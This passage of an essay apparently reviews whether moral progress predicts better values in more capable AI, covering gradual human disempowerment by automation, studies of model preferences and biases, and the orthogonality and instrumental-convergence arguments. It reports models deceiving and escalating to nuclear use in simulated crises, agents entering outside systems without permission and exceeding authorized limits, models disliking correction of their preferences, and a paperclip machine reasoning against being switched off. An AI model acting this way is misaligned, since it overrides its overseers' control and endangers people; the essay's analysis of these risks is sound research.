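The evidence that better reasoning and reading fiction widened people's moral concern is mixed. Average scores on intelligence tests rose by about three points a decade through much of the twentieth century, and Pinker suggests that better abstract reasoning made people better at thinking impartially. But eight of the fifteen officials who met at Wannsee in 1942 to coordinate the murder of Europe's Jews held doctorates. The historian Lynn Hunt argued that eighteenth-century novels helped give rise to human rights by letting readers share the feelings of servants and other people unlike themselves. A 2013 experiment found that reading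 literary fiction temporarily made people better at recognising emotions, but a larger replication did not find this effect.

Of these explanations, reasoning still comes closest to what the argument about AI requires, because it changes values and does not depend on anyone's ability to punish. The woman in the village could have turned Baalsrud away at no risk, but she sheltered him and put her family in danger. Reasoning extended the concern she already had for her son to a stranger, which it could not have done if she had cared about nobody.

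### Security, growth and energy

In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell suggest that the width of the moral circle depends on how threatened people feel. They compare this flexibility to that of some water fleas, which grow protective spines only if they detect predators. Distrusting outsiders was useful to our ancestors where they met hostile strangers, disease or hunger, but wider cooperation was less risky where they were safe. Modern states with police, medicine and plentiful food have made many people safe enough to develop an inclusive morality.

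On this theory, people's values really do change, but they can change back. A politician can also set off the old response by describing a minority as criminal or diseased, whether or not the threat is real.

The economist Benjamin Friedman argues in *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* (2005) that people become more tolerant when their living standards are rising, because they can feel successful by comparing themselves with their own past and have less need to stay ahead of others. When incomes stagnate, he argues, they become more protective of their rank. The Nazi share of the German vote rose from under 3 percent in 1928 to 37 percent in July 1932, during the Depression. Friedman acknowledges an exception in the United States, where the Depression led Americans to elect Franklin Roosevelt and build a welfare state. If he is right, even a very rich society could become less tolerant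 once its economy stopped growing.

In *Freedom Rising* (2013), the political scientist Christian Welzel argues that people value freedoms when they can use them. A subsistence farmer who cannot read gains little from a free press. As people get more money, education and contacts, they come to want freedom for themselves and others, and then demand laws that guarantee it. Inglehart, in a passage Sauer quotes, adds that development replaces command and obedience with bargaining, which people can do only if they have something others want.

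Surveys support Welzel and Inglehart on attitudes such as tolerance of homosexuality, but not on concern for strangers, which is no greater in richer countries. Security also cannot be enough on its own, since the richest slave owners had very little reason to fear hunger or poverty.

The historian Ian Morris links a society's values to how it gets its energy. He estimates that foragers used around 5,000 kilocalories per person a day, including fuel, and that Americans in 2000 used about 230,000. Sauer summarises the values Morris links to each energy source.

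| Source of energy | Hierarchy | Violence |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | Mostly disapprove | Fairly tolerant |
| Farming | Approve | Less tolerant |
| Fossil fuels | Mostly disapprove | Very intolerant |

Morris argues in *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015) that societies whose values suit their way of life tend to displace those whose values do not. Large farming societies needed peasants who accepted landlords and kings. Industrial economies did better with educated workers who could change jobs and trust strangers, so barriers of birth and sex became a disadvantage. Sauer mentions a study by Jeremy Greenwood and colleagues, who called washing machines and other household appliances "engines of liberation" because they helped women take paid work.

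Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union also ran on fossil fuels, but they were violent and repressive. Morris can reply that they lost to more liberal rivals, though the Soviet Union lasted almost seventy years and did much to defeat Germany. Sauer thinks Morris exaggerates the differences between societies, since every society has some preference for peace and equality, and the source of energy only shifts the emphasis. He also says the end of fossil fuels could bring the one combination missing from the table, a very unequal and very violent society, but he thinks good institutions could prevent it.

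If Morris is even partly right, liberal values spread at least partly because they helped societies that needed educated and mobile workers. They might stop helping once machines did the work, and could then decline.

### When rulers no longer need people

States have existed for about five thousand years, but democracy has been common for only about two hundred. Garfinkel (2021), in *Is democracy a fad?*, argues that industrialization may have helped democracy spread and that automation could reverse this. He draws on the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. Landowners had good reason to fear voters, because a government can easily divide up an estate. A car factory is harder to divide, and its owner can threaten to build the next one elsewhere. Factory owners also profit when the state educates their workers. Workers crowded into cities can strike or riot, and conscripts can refuse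 to fight until they get the vote.

Automation could undo most of these changes. If machines did the work and the fighting, nobody would need to fear a strike or a mutiny, and machines might also put down protests. Rulers would gain little from educating people and have more to fear from elections, because a large population without wages would probably vote to redistribute the income of the machines' owners. Garfinkel therefore thinks a return to mostly dictatorial government is more likely than not, though he puts limited trust in any theory of why democracy arose. Lee Drutman and Yascha Mounk made a similar argument in *When the Robots Rise* (The National Interest, 2016). They expected democracy to fail if automation destroyed the middle class that has sustained it.

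According to von Knebel's review of the evidence, most European universal suffrage laws passed around the time of major wars, when governments needed soldiers and taxes and offered political rights in return. Von Knebel doubts that fear of revolt was the main cause, partly because countries with heavily armed citizens are no more likely to be democracies. Investment in schools also seems to raise economic growth, but the benefits take decades to arrive and are widely spread, so an individual factory owner had little reason to pay for schools.

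His review probably makes rulers' calculations look more important than they were, because he deliberately focuses on transitions that rulers began or assisted and leaves out revolutions. He also cites Earl Grey, the British prime minister, who said his electoral reform was meant "to prevent the necessity of revolution", which sounds much like fear of revolt.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend the argument beyond democracy in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They think economies, cultures and states have served human interests largely because they could not run without people. A state needs people to do its work, pay its taxes and staff its army and police, and officials or soldiers can refuse orders they find monstrous. As AI replaces people in these roles, humans could lose influence step by step without any AI system seizing power. David Duvenaud, a co-author, told Rob Wiblin in 2025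 that "life can only get so bad when you're needed", and that Western states have treated their citizens well for the last two or three centuries because they needed them.

The history of forced labour shows that being useful protects people only if they can withhold their work, or if they do it much better when they are free. Planters in the Caribbean needed their slaves more than almost any modern employer needs his staff, and they used terror to make them work. Labour became scarce after the Black Death killed a third or more of Europe's population. Serfdom then faded in England, but in the following centuries landlords in Poland, Prussia and Russia bound their peasants more tightly to the land.

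Oil states show what can happen when a government does not depend on its citizens' work. *Position* (2026), which argues for taxing the use of AI systems, cites Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as examples and claims that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where governments have used oil money to give citizens free health care, subsidised fuel and public jobs. The Gulf monarchies have mostly kept their citizens comfortable without letting them choose their rulers. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. It is a better example than the Gulf for the paper's advice to pass tax laws before governments lose the incentive to do so.

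A government may also start preparing early for an economy that no longer depends on workers. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) gives a mathematical model of an economy financed partly by workers' savings. Since the value of those savings depends on future wages, the best policy in the model can be to reduce reliance on them before they lose their current value. The result concerns finance and depends on the model's assumptions. But if rulers reasoned the same way about soldiers or taxpayers, people could lose bargaining power while still doing most of the work.

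In response to Kulveit and colleagues, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that wages may disappear but points out that humans would still own the machines. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, and if they do earn wages, governments can tax them. The more likely result is then that a small group of humans holds most of the power, at least if AI systems do what their owners want. The essay estimates that the disempowerment of everyone, including the owners, is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. This is a serious objection, but most people own few shares and would depend on the goodwill of those who own many.

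In *Also very rough response*, Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, answers that ordinary savers may find it hard to invest in the whole of a radically changing economy, and that property rights may be less stable than they look. He compares future owners to English aristocrats, who had land and political connections but mostly missed out on the wealth of the Industrial Revolution. The comparison is partly reassuring, since many aristocratic families kept their houses and a comfortable income long after the country had stopped needing them, but Russian aristocrats lost everything in 1917. Duvenaud admits he has no decisive argument that humans couldn't keep collecting a small rent forever.

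In *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, Boix (2021) agrees that AI could cause enough inequality to destabilise democracies, but thinks growth and capable governments may soften the effect. The political scientists Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi found in 1997 that no democracy richer than Argentina was in 1975 had ever collapsed. But all the rich democracies in their data depended on human workers, so the finding may not hold in an automated economy.

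Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that these scenarios show people losing power without resisting. Kulveit and colleagues, and others with similar accounts, describe feedback in which each loss of influence leads to the next, but they leave out feedback in the other direction, such as protest movements and new laws. People may react to what they expect AI to do long before it does it, much as depositors can ruin a sound bank by expecting it to fail. Jedlička is right that such resistance has been common in history. But workers have much more leverage if they strike while their employer still needs them than if they wait until machines can do their jobs.

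Some explanations attribute the trends to causes that depend on equality or mutual need. Those causes would weaken if one person, state or machine became far stronger than everyone else and no longer needed them.

| Explanation | Main route | Rough equality of power? | Mutual need? |
|---|---|---|---|
| State enforcement | Incentives | No, but someone must be stronger than the offender | Only to restrain the ruler, who needs taxpayers |
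| Self-control (Elias) | Habits learned under enforcement | Not once people have the habit | Yes, to reward restraint |
| Trade | Incentives | Partly, since the strong can take instead of buying | Yes |
| Nuclear deterrence | Incentives | Yes, each side must be able to strike back | No |
| Checks on rulers | Incentives | Yes, others must be able to remove the ruler | No, though it helps |
| Reasoning | Values | No, though Singer's account starts among people who must justify themselves to each other | No, with the same qualification |
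| Security and growth | Values that depend on conditions | No | No, but people must feel safe or see their lives improve |
| Energy capture (Morris) | Values that suit the economy | No | Yes, for liberal values |
| Dependence on labour | Incentives | Partly, since people must be able to withhold their work | Yes |

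## Measured values and conduct of AI models as they grow more capable

If premise 4 is right, more capable AI models should tend to have better values than weaker ones. Researchers test this by asking models what they prefer or approve of, or by giving them a task and recording what they do. The two methods often give conflicting results, and so far neither has shown a general improvement. Some tendencies get better with capability, some get worse, and several show no trend.

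### Preferences from forced choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models which of two short descriptions of the world they would prefer. The models could answer only "A" or "B". The 500 descriptions included "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". Because the order of the options can affect the answer, the researchers asked each question in both orders and pooled the results.

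They then looked for a set of scores that would explain the choices. Each outcome x gets an average score μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which allows for wavering. The probability that a model picks x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, for example, the model picks the higher-scoring outcome 84 percent of the time. A good fit means that the choices follow a single ranking. Cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, make the fit worse.

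The next table shows what changed with capability. Mazeika and colleagues mostly measured capability by accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects.

| Measure | Change in more capable models |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Cycles became rarer, falling below 1 percent in the largest models |
| Answers to open-ended questions | Matched the model's own top-ranked outcome more often, over 60 percent of the time in the largest models |
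| Agreement between models | Rankings became more alike |
| Gaining power by force | Ranked lower, with some exceptions |
| Gaining power by other means | No trend |
| Having their own preferences reversed | Ranked lower |

Most of these changes concern how orderly the preferences are, and a model can have orderly preferences whatever it values most, as the orthogonality thesis implies. The growing dislike of coercive power is the clearest improvement.

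The last row worries Mazeika and colleagues, although they say it does not show that current models resist correction. They described futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had flipped, and found that larger models disliked the bigger flips more. But anyone with consistent values would do the same. A person who would rather save a thousand lives than own a parrot would not want that preference reversed. The result is bad mainly if the model's values are wrong, because a model attached to them may be harder to correct.

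### Unequal weights on human lives

GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, made choices that implied it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

Mazeika and colleagues calculated these exchange rates rather than taking them from direct answers. For each country, they fitted a curve, U(N) = a ln N + b, to the scores for saving N lives there. Outcomes with equal scores count as equally good, so if two countries have the same a and their values of b differ by d, one life in the favoured country is worth e^(d/a) lives in the other.

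The exchange rate depends heavily on a, which measures how much the number of lives affects the model's choices. Let d be 0.23, with variances of 0.5 as before. When the numbers of lives are equal, the model picks the favoured country 59 percent of the time, which is a slight lean. With that same lean, the exchange rate is about 1.3 to 1 if a is 1, and about 10 to 1 if a is 0.1. A rate of 10 to 1 could therefore mean that the model's choices barely depend on how many lives are at stake, which is a serious fault but a different one from a strong bias against Americans.

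In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare lives in the same 11 countries on two rating scales. On a four-point scale without a neutral answer, it favoured some countries over others, much as Mazeika and colleagues had found. On a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, it chose "No preference" for every pair. Khan and colleagues conclude that the format largely produced the apparent bias. They averaged ratings instead of calculating exchange rates, so this is not an exact replication.

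The objection is good, but it does not explain away the bias. "No preference" is the answer a company would want its model to give. A bias that appears only under pressure would also still matter wherever a model had to choose, for example in ranking patients for a scarce treatment. Nor does the objection address the growth in consistency.

Other results give more reason for caution about models' stated values. Khan and colleagues gave five models an opinion survey and found that reversing the order of the answer options often shifted responses by more than the typical difference between countries. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of psychological tests on models, warns that scores on moral questionnaires may not reflect stable beliefs. For example, models adjust their moral arguments to the political identity a prompt suggests.

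Models' numerical answers seem to be less consistent than their simple choices. If a person would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another, they should also pay $10 to swap the second for the first. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked models for such figures on a user's behalf and found that no single utility function could reproduce them (*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*). The study tested models' guesses about somebody else's preferences, so it does not refute the finding that models' own choices follow a ranking.

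### Whether preferences affect a model's work

A ranking of outcomes would matter much more if models acted on it. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first repeated the forced-choice procedure with seven newer models. The fitted rankings predicted about 94 percent of the choices held back for testing, so the orderly preferences are real in that sense.

They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for a competition. If the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome from either the top or the bottom third of the model's own ranking. Three other language models judged the entries without knowing which third the outcome came from.

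| Comparison | How often the first side won |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against dispreferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Plea for a strong effort against no plea | 76.8% |
| Harmful cause against no cause | 40.5% |

Offering a model its stated preference made no detectable difference to the quality of its writing. The other two rows show that the models could write better or worse, and that the judges would notice the difference.

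This is strong evidence against treating the rankings as goals the models pursue. It is weaker evidence that they have no such goals, because most of the outcomes were numbers of lives saved in one group or another, and a conscientious writer would work equally hard to save either group. But the models did worse work for causes that developers commonly train them to reject, so at least some trained aversions affect conduct.

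### Concern for animals in answers and bookings

Animals are a useful test of how far models extend the moral circle, because efforts to make AI fair have mostly focused on human groups. In *Speciesism in AI*, Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models on 1,003 user statements, such as praise for a pigskin jacket or excitement about a pheasant hunt. On average, the models classified 86 percent of the statements as speciesist (discriminating by species) but judged only 34 percent morally wrong.

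More capable models did not consistently classify more of the statements as wrong. The share was 30, 19 and 21 percent for three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.7 and 4), and it fell with each new version of Google's Gemini. This is clearly not a widening moral circle, but whether it counts as getting worse depends on whether one thinks the practices are wrong. Gwern raises the same difficulty about human history.

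The same study also compared seven models with people, and the result depended on the question. On a standard questionnaire, the models expressed less speciesism than Americans did. But in a hypothetical choice between two sinking boats, they nearly always saved one human instead of a hundred dogs or pigs, and they favoured humans more strongly than American adults had. When asked whether to give a medicine to a human or a chimpanzee with equal mental abilities, the models showed no preference, while people chose the human. Jotautaitė and colleagues tentatively suggest that models give more weight to mental capacity than to species.

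Wording also affected the answers in a separate test of older models. Asking whether it is okay to experiment on an animal produced more harmful answers than asking whether it is problematic, according to Faunalytics' summary of the test, *Assessing Artificial Intelligence For Animal Welfare Biases*.

*Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues, 2026) tested conduct instead. Ten recent models acted as travel agents for customers who never mentioned animal welfare. For example, a customer might want an authentic cultural experience in Seville, and the model would search a list of activities and buy a ticket. The list always contained at least one activity that exploits animals, such as a bullfight, and at least one that does not.

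An agent that picked activities at random would have avoided the exploitative ones 65 percent of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 avoided them 64.7 percent of the time, and the other nine models between 19 and 40 percent. Yet the models apparently had the relevant information, since *Would your AI travel agent book a bullfight?*, a forum post about the test, reports that they can name the welfare concerns with bullfighting when asked directly.

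Random choice is not really a fair standard here, because the researchers wrote the descriptions so that the exploitative activity would match the customer's request best. A low score may therefore show obedience to the customer more than indifference to bulls. The researchers also ran the test with different standing instructions, in which the travel company said it favoured experiences that are good for people, animals and places. The table compares four of the models.

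| Model | Avoided exploitation, neutral company | Avoided exploitation, ethical company |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37% | 54% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 36% | 58% |
| GPT-5.5 | 19% | At least 88% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65% | 94% |

GPT-4.1 is one of the two oldest models in the test. GPT-5.5 treated animals worse than GPT-4.1 did when nobody mentioned them, but much better when the company did. The simplest explanation is that newer models are better at working out what their employer or customer wants. Brazilek and colleagues accept that this may explain part of the improvement. If so, greater capability made the model's conduct depend more on other people's values and did little to improve the model's own values.

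### Simulated nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) gave three models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, the role of a national leader with nuclear weapons. Each pair played six games, and each model also played once against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Every turn, both sides simultaneously announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announced intention. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

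| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic strike or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of games | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Each model took part 14 times, counting both sides of its game against itself, so the first column corresponds to 12, 11 and 9 uses. All-out war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice because the simulation occasionally replaced a player's action with a more extreme one to imitate accidents. In 95 percent of games both sides made nuclear threats or put their forces on alert, which are much milder steps than using a weapon.

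Eight of the actions were concessions, and no model chose one, even when losing badly. Real leaders have faced many crises since 1945 without using a nuclear weapon, and some made concessions to end them, as both sides did in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

The models' conduct at low stakes poorly predicted their conduct at high stakes. Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 percent of the time at low levels of conflict, but were usually more aggressive than its announcements once the conflict approached or passed the nuclear threshold. GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in one of its six games without a deadline and in all eight games with a deadline. Payne cautions that the deadline games also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference.

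Bluffing is a normal part of crisis strategy, and because these were games, a model that played a ruthless leader may have been following its script. Payne's games also had no human players for comparison, though he cites a 2024 study in which models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. He did not compare weaker and stronger versions of the same model, so the games can't show whether this behavior changes as models grow more capable. They do show that training models to be polite and helpful did not give them a strong reluctance to use nuclear weapons in this role.

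### Values that follow the training text

Models' concern for animals seems to closely resemble the concern in human writing. In the booking test, the models avoided a swim with dolphins in Hawaii 83 percent of the time but a marine park in Orlando only 1 percent of the time, although both keep marine animals captive. Brazilek and colleagues found that the more attention an activity's welfare problems received in searches, news articles and Wikipedia, the more often the models avoided it. The rank correlation was 0.58, though there were only 13 scenarios. Jotautaitė and colleagues found that models condemned fur more often than meat, as people in Western countries tend to do.

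Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used this dependence on text in *ProgressGym*. They collected books, laws, newspapers and other writing from the thirteenth to the twenty-first century. For each century, they further trained a small and a large version of Llama 3, a model Meta released in 2024, on that century's texts. They then trained all 18 models to follow instructions, using examples chosen to convey no moral preferences. They measured each model's morals and worldview along 19 dimensions with a set of 5,104 questions.

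The researchers use each model as a stand-in for the people of its time. Religious content in the texts peaks in the sixteenth century, during the Reformation, and drops sharply after the seventeenth. A model trained on sixteenth-century books would presumably rate heresy as more serious than one trained on modern newspapers. The stand-ins are imperfect, because Llama 3 had already learned from a huge amount of modern text, and few people in the Middle Ages could write.

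If a model's values come from its training text, a more capable model should reproduce the morals of that text more accurately, but there is no particular reason to expect it to improve on them. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier research that fits this view, in which larger models matched human moral and political values more closely. Learning values from text could also explain why the rankings in *Utility Engineering* became more alike, since developers train their models on much of the same writing.

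That is partly reassuring, because modern writing mostly condemns slavery and torture. But a similarly capable model trained on the writing of 1700 would have learned from many authors who accepted both. Qiu and colleagues also worry that widely used models could reinforce today's moral mistakes, so they propose training models to follow and predict changes in human values rather than simply repeat current ones.

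### Developers' reports and the training confound

Recent reports from developers do not show steady improvement either. Anthropic's rating of alignment risk, the danger that a model will act against its developers' intentions, rose from "very low" for Claude Opus 5 to "low" for its successor, Opus 5.5. The increase does not necessarily mean that Opus 5.5 has worse values, because the risk also depends on how much damage a model could do. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Reuters, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests. During 2026, AI agents from both companies entered outside organizations' computer systems without permission.

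Even if each new model had behaved better than the last, we would not know that capability was the reason. Developers also give newer models more alignment training, which is intended to make them honest, harmless and willing to accept correction, and they keep changing its methods. The next table illustrates the problem with invented scores for good conduct, out of 100.

| | Old alignment training | New alignment training |
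|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 60 | Not tested |
| Stronger model | Not tested | 80 |

If the stronger model would have scored 75 with the old training, capability accounts for most of the improvement. But if it would have scored 50, greater capability lowered the score and the new training more than made up for it. The two released models would have the same scores in either case, but only the first case would support premise 4.

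The same problem affects apparent declines. A developer might train its models to lecture users less, which would lower their scores on the animal statements even if their concern for animals had not fallen. Many companies also keep details such as model size secret, so *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025), a test of models on utilitarian dilemmas, could not properly examine the effect of size.

To isolate the effect of capability, researchers would have to train models of several sizes on the same text, give them the same alignment training and test their conduct in the same situations. The pairs of models in *ProgressGym* come fairly close to this design, since both models for each century learned from the same historical texts. The comparisons in *Utility Engineering* include models from different developers, so training varied along with capability.

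A well-controlled experiment might still find that the same alignment training works better on stronger models because they more easily understand what their trainers want. This benefit of capability would depend on the trainers wanting the right things, much as GPT-5.5 avoided harming bulls only after the travel company had said it cared about animals.

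## From human history to trained AI systems

Tests of AI models have not shown that greater capability improves their values, so the case for expecting such improvement still depends largely on human history. People who find that history reassuring usually add a claim about how minds learn or where aggression comes from.

### The optimistic case

In *Are Intelligent Agents More Ethical?*, the blogger Peter McCluskey reports that Sumner thinks agents have tended to become more ethical as they became more intelligent, and is cautiously optimistic that the trend will continue once AI systems are smarter than humans. McCluskey notes that one could extend the trend back before human history, since cooperation between single cells gave rise to animals and plants.

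Sumner defended a more developed version against the podcaster Liron Shapira in Doom Debates' *Will AI Have a Moral Compass?* (2025), which also discussed the Nazis as an outlier in history. According to McCluskey's blog, Bayesian Investor, Sumner follows the philosopher Richard Rorty, who thought moral truths depend on what particular societies have come to accept. On this view, an AI system would not have to discover eternal moral facts. Sumner also claims that an AI system that does not share its makers' values may well have better ethics than one that does. For example, a superintelligent machine built by the Nazis would have felt more empathy for Jews if it had not shared Nazi values. Modern societies probably make moral mistakes too, and a wiser machine could correct them.

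In a 2023 blog post, Aaronson granted that a superintelligence could care only about making paperclips, but he denied that this was a trivial assumption. Such a machine would have mastered human moral philosophy, if only to deceive people, yet would never use it to question its own goal. He added that if knowledge and goals were unrelated in practice, we could not regard education as a way of making people better.

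*Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* (2024), by the philosopher Leonard Dung, retells Aaronson's main historical example, in which very few great scientists supported the Nazis, and most outstanding researchers in Germany and Austria soon left and spoke out against Hitler, unlike much of the population. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because many of them were Jewish or had Jewish relatives and were forced out of the universities by a law of April 1933. Those researchers did not need unusual moral insight to oppose Hitler. Two German Nobel laureates in physics, Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, campaigned for him, and nearly half of Germany's doctors joined the Nazi Party.

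Language models give the optimists a better argument. The first campaigners against slavery had to develop their case against prevailing opinion. A language model learns from their pamphlets, their opponents' replies and two centuries of later writing about human rights, so it starts with the written results of moral progress. An essay in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, even argues that AI systems are likely to be more virtuous than people, and that developers should build them to weigh moral arguments and sometimes change their priorities as a result.

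In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), Pinker offers another reason not to fear AI that does not depend on the decline of violence. He defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, which is different from wanting something. He argues that humans combine intelligence with a drive to dominate rivals because they evolved through natural selection, which is competitive. No law requires every intelligent agent to have this drive, so engineers could build a very intelligent machine without it. If Pinker is right, an AI system might learn the arguments against slavery without having the desires of a slave owner.

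### Intelligence and final goals

Pinker's distinction between intelligence and goals is very close to the orthogonality thesis, which people who fear AI use to argue for the opposite conclusion. The thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named in 2012, is that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. Intelligence here means the ability to achieve goals, whatever they are. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, unlike money, which people usually want for what it buys. The thesis has a few exceptions. For example, an agent cannot have a goal too complex for it to represent, and an agent that wanted above all to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long.

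The thesis is about what is possible, so it allows intelligence and good values to go together in practice, as the psychologists Myers and Everett point out in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (2026). They think more capable models do tend to match human moral intuitions more closely, but attribute this to developers' safety training. A capable model without that training does not match them as closely.

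Pinker's distinction between goals and intelligence implies that a smarter machine need not want to dominate anyone, but also that it need not be kind. It might also seek power without valuing it for its own sake. Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argue that resources, influence and staying switched on are useful for almost any goal, a claim known as instrumental convergence. For example, a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips can work out that it will make fewer of them if someone turns it off.

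Pinker replies that a system smart enough to turn all matter into paperclips would not misunderstand its instructions so badly, because understanding what people mean is part of intelligence. His argument works against stories about literal-minded genies, but not against the machine Aaronson describes, which understands exactly what its makers wanted and does not care.

Pinker also trusts engineers to test AI systems and improve them step by step. Death rates from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95 percent from their peaks in the early twentieth century, largely because governments and engineers studied what went wrong. But they could learn from these accidents only because they were still alive and in charge afterward. Pinker argues that an AI system could do little without human cooperation. That is true as long as the system depends on people to build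 its chips and run its power stations, but automation could end that dependence.

Dung defends the orthogonality thesis against the idea that a superintelligence would reason its way to good goals. He grants that it might know what morality requires and be able to change its goals, but argues that in most situations it would have no reason to. In an example Soares uses, a machine's only final goal is to make titanium cubes. It expects to make a million cubes if it keeps this goal, but only a thousand if it adopts human values, since it would then spend its time on other things. The machine judges the change by the number of cubes, so it keeps its original goal, however well it understands ethics.

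In some situations, changing its values would help the machine make more cubes. Suppose people can inspect its goals and refuse to sell it titanium unless it comes to share their values. If it could make only 500 cubes without their help but a thousand with it, becoming trustworthy would be the better choice. The machine then has a reason to improve its values, but only because it needs people's cooperation.

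Dung's argument is less convincing for an agent with many partly conflicting concerns. People have such concerns, and trained networks may too. Such an agent can use some of its values to criticise other values, as people did when they noticed that their talk of natural rights did not fit with owning slaves. Bayesian Investor makes a similar point about Sumner's Nazi machine, which could probably correct Nazi values only if they contradicted each other.

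Some philosophers think reason itself would correct a bad goal. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain unless it falls on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over slight discomfort on Wednesday. He has no false beliefs about Tuesdays and makes no mistake in logic, yet his preference seems irrational. If a goal can be irrational in this way, perhaps a superintelligence would see that paperclips are not worth pursuing.

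This objection to the orthogonality thesis would protect people only if objective moral facts existed, the machine recognised them, and recognising them motivated it. Dung rejects the objection. Parfit's example also suggests a problem with it, because the man is well informed and logical but still does not care about Tuesdays. A machine could likewise be extremely good at prediction and planning and still have a goal that Parfit would call irrational.

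Psychopaths provide a way to test whether understanding other people leads to caring about them. Sumner expects psychopaths to be incapable of empathy because something is missing from their cognition. McCluskey thinks they can empathise when it suits them, although he cites only an answer from an AI search engine. A 2013 brain-imaging study by Harma Meffert and colleagues provides better evidence. When psychopathic offenders watched videos of people being hurt or comforted, their brains responded less than other people's. When the researchers asked them to empathise, most of the difference disappeared. The offenders seem to have had much of the ability to empathise but did not use it spontaneously.

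### Kindness as an accident of evolution

Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answer the argument from human kindness in *Humans tend to get kinder as they get smarter or wiser*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They accept that at least some people become kinder as they learn and reflect, but regard this as a contingent fact about humans. People have preferences about their own preferences, such as wanting to be less selfish, and these influence how they change. An AI system's preferences about its preferences would probably be as strange as its other goals, so reflection might change it without making it more like a kind person.

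*Human Values Are Contingent* suggests that empathy arose because our ancestors needed to predict whether others in their group were friends or enemies. Brains are hard to predict, but each ancestor had a similar brain to use as a template, and could imagine being the other person to see what they would think. Doing this also stirred some of their own feelings, which is why people wince when they see a rock land on someone else's toe.

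A neural network does not start with a humanlike brain, so Soares and Yudkowsky expect it to learn about people the way it would learn about anything else unlike itself. It could then predict a person's pain without reacting with anything like a wince. They compare such a network to a robot arm, which lifts things without blood or skin.

They call this account a guess and admit that it oversimplifies. It also fits language models less well than a chess program. A language model learns from text that people wrote, so it may use much of the same machinery to predict what a kind person would say and to produce its own answers. If so, training could create something like the human shortcut by a different route. But the model might instead be like an actor who plays a saint convincingly for years without becoming one, and we do not know which comparison is closer.

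Soares and Yudkowsky think cultural history was a matter of luck too. In their view, Christian universalism, the belief that God made all people and that all are equal before him, played an important part in ending slavery. The belief may have spread partly because it led Christians to send out missionaries. They add that few societies have tested whether universal concern can survive for a century or two without such a religion.

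The Quakers' role in abolition supports this account. But many slave owners were also Christians, and revolutionary France abolished slavery in 1794 while radicals were closing churches. Christian belief was not the only route to abolition, although the French revolutionaries had grown up in a Christian society. Soares and Yudkowsky also warn against expecting good results from raising an AI system like a child, because a different kind of mind would react differently to the same events.

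If kindness is an accident of human evolution, so are the jealousy and love of status that made many rulers cruel. An AI system might not be jealous or care about status. Pessimists reply that indifference would be dangerous enough, because a machine with the goal of making titanium cubes could use up the resources people need without hating anyone.

### Cooperation with whom

McCluskey separates two claims that Sumner treats as one. The first is that cooperative agents, with ethics at least as advanced as ours, will dominate the future. McCluskey thinks this is more than 90 percent likely, because cooperation makes groups richer and more capable. The second is that these agents will cooperate with us, and he finds the evidence for this much weaker. The investors, insurers and captains behind an eighteenth-century slaving voyage, for example, cooperated very effectively with each other to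 transport and sell enslaved people.

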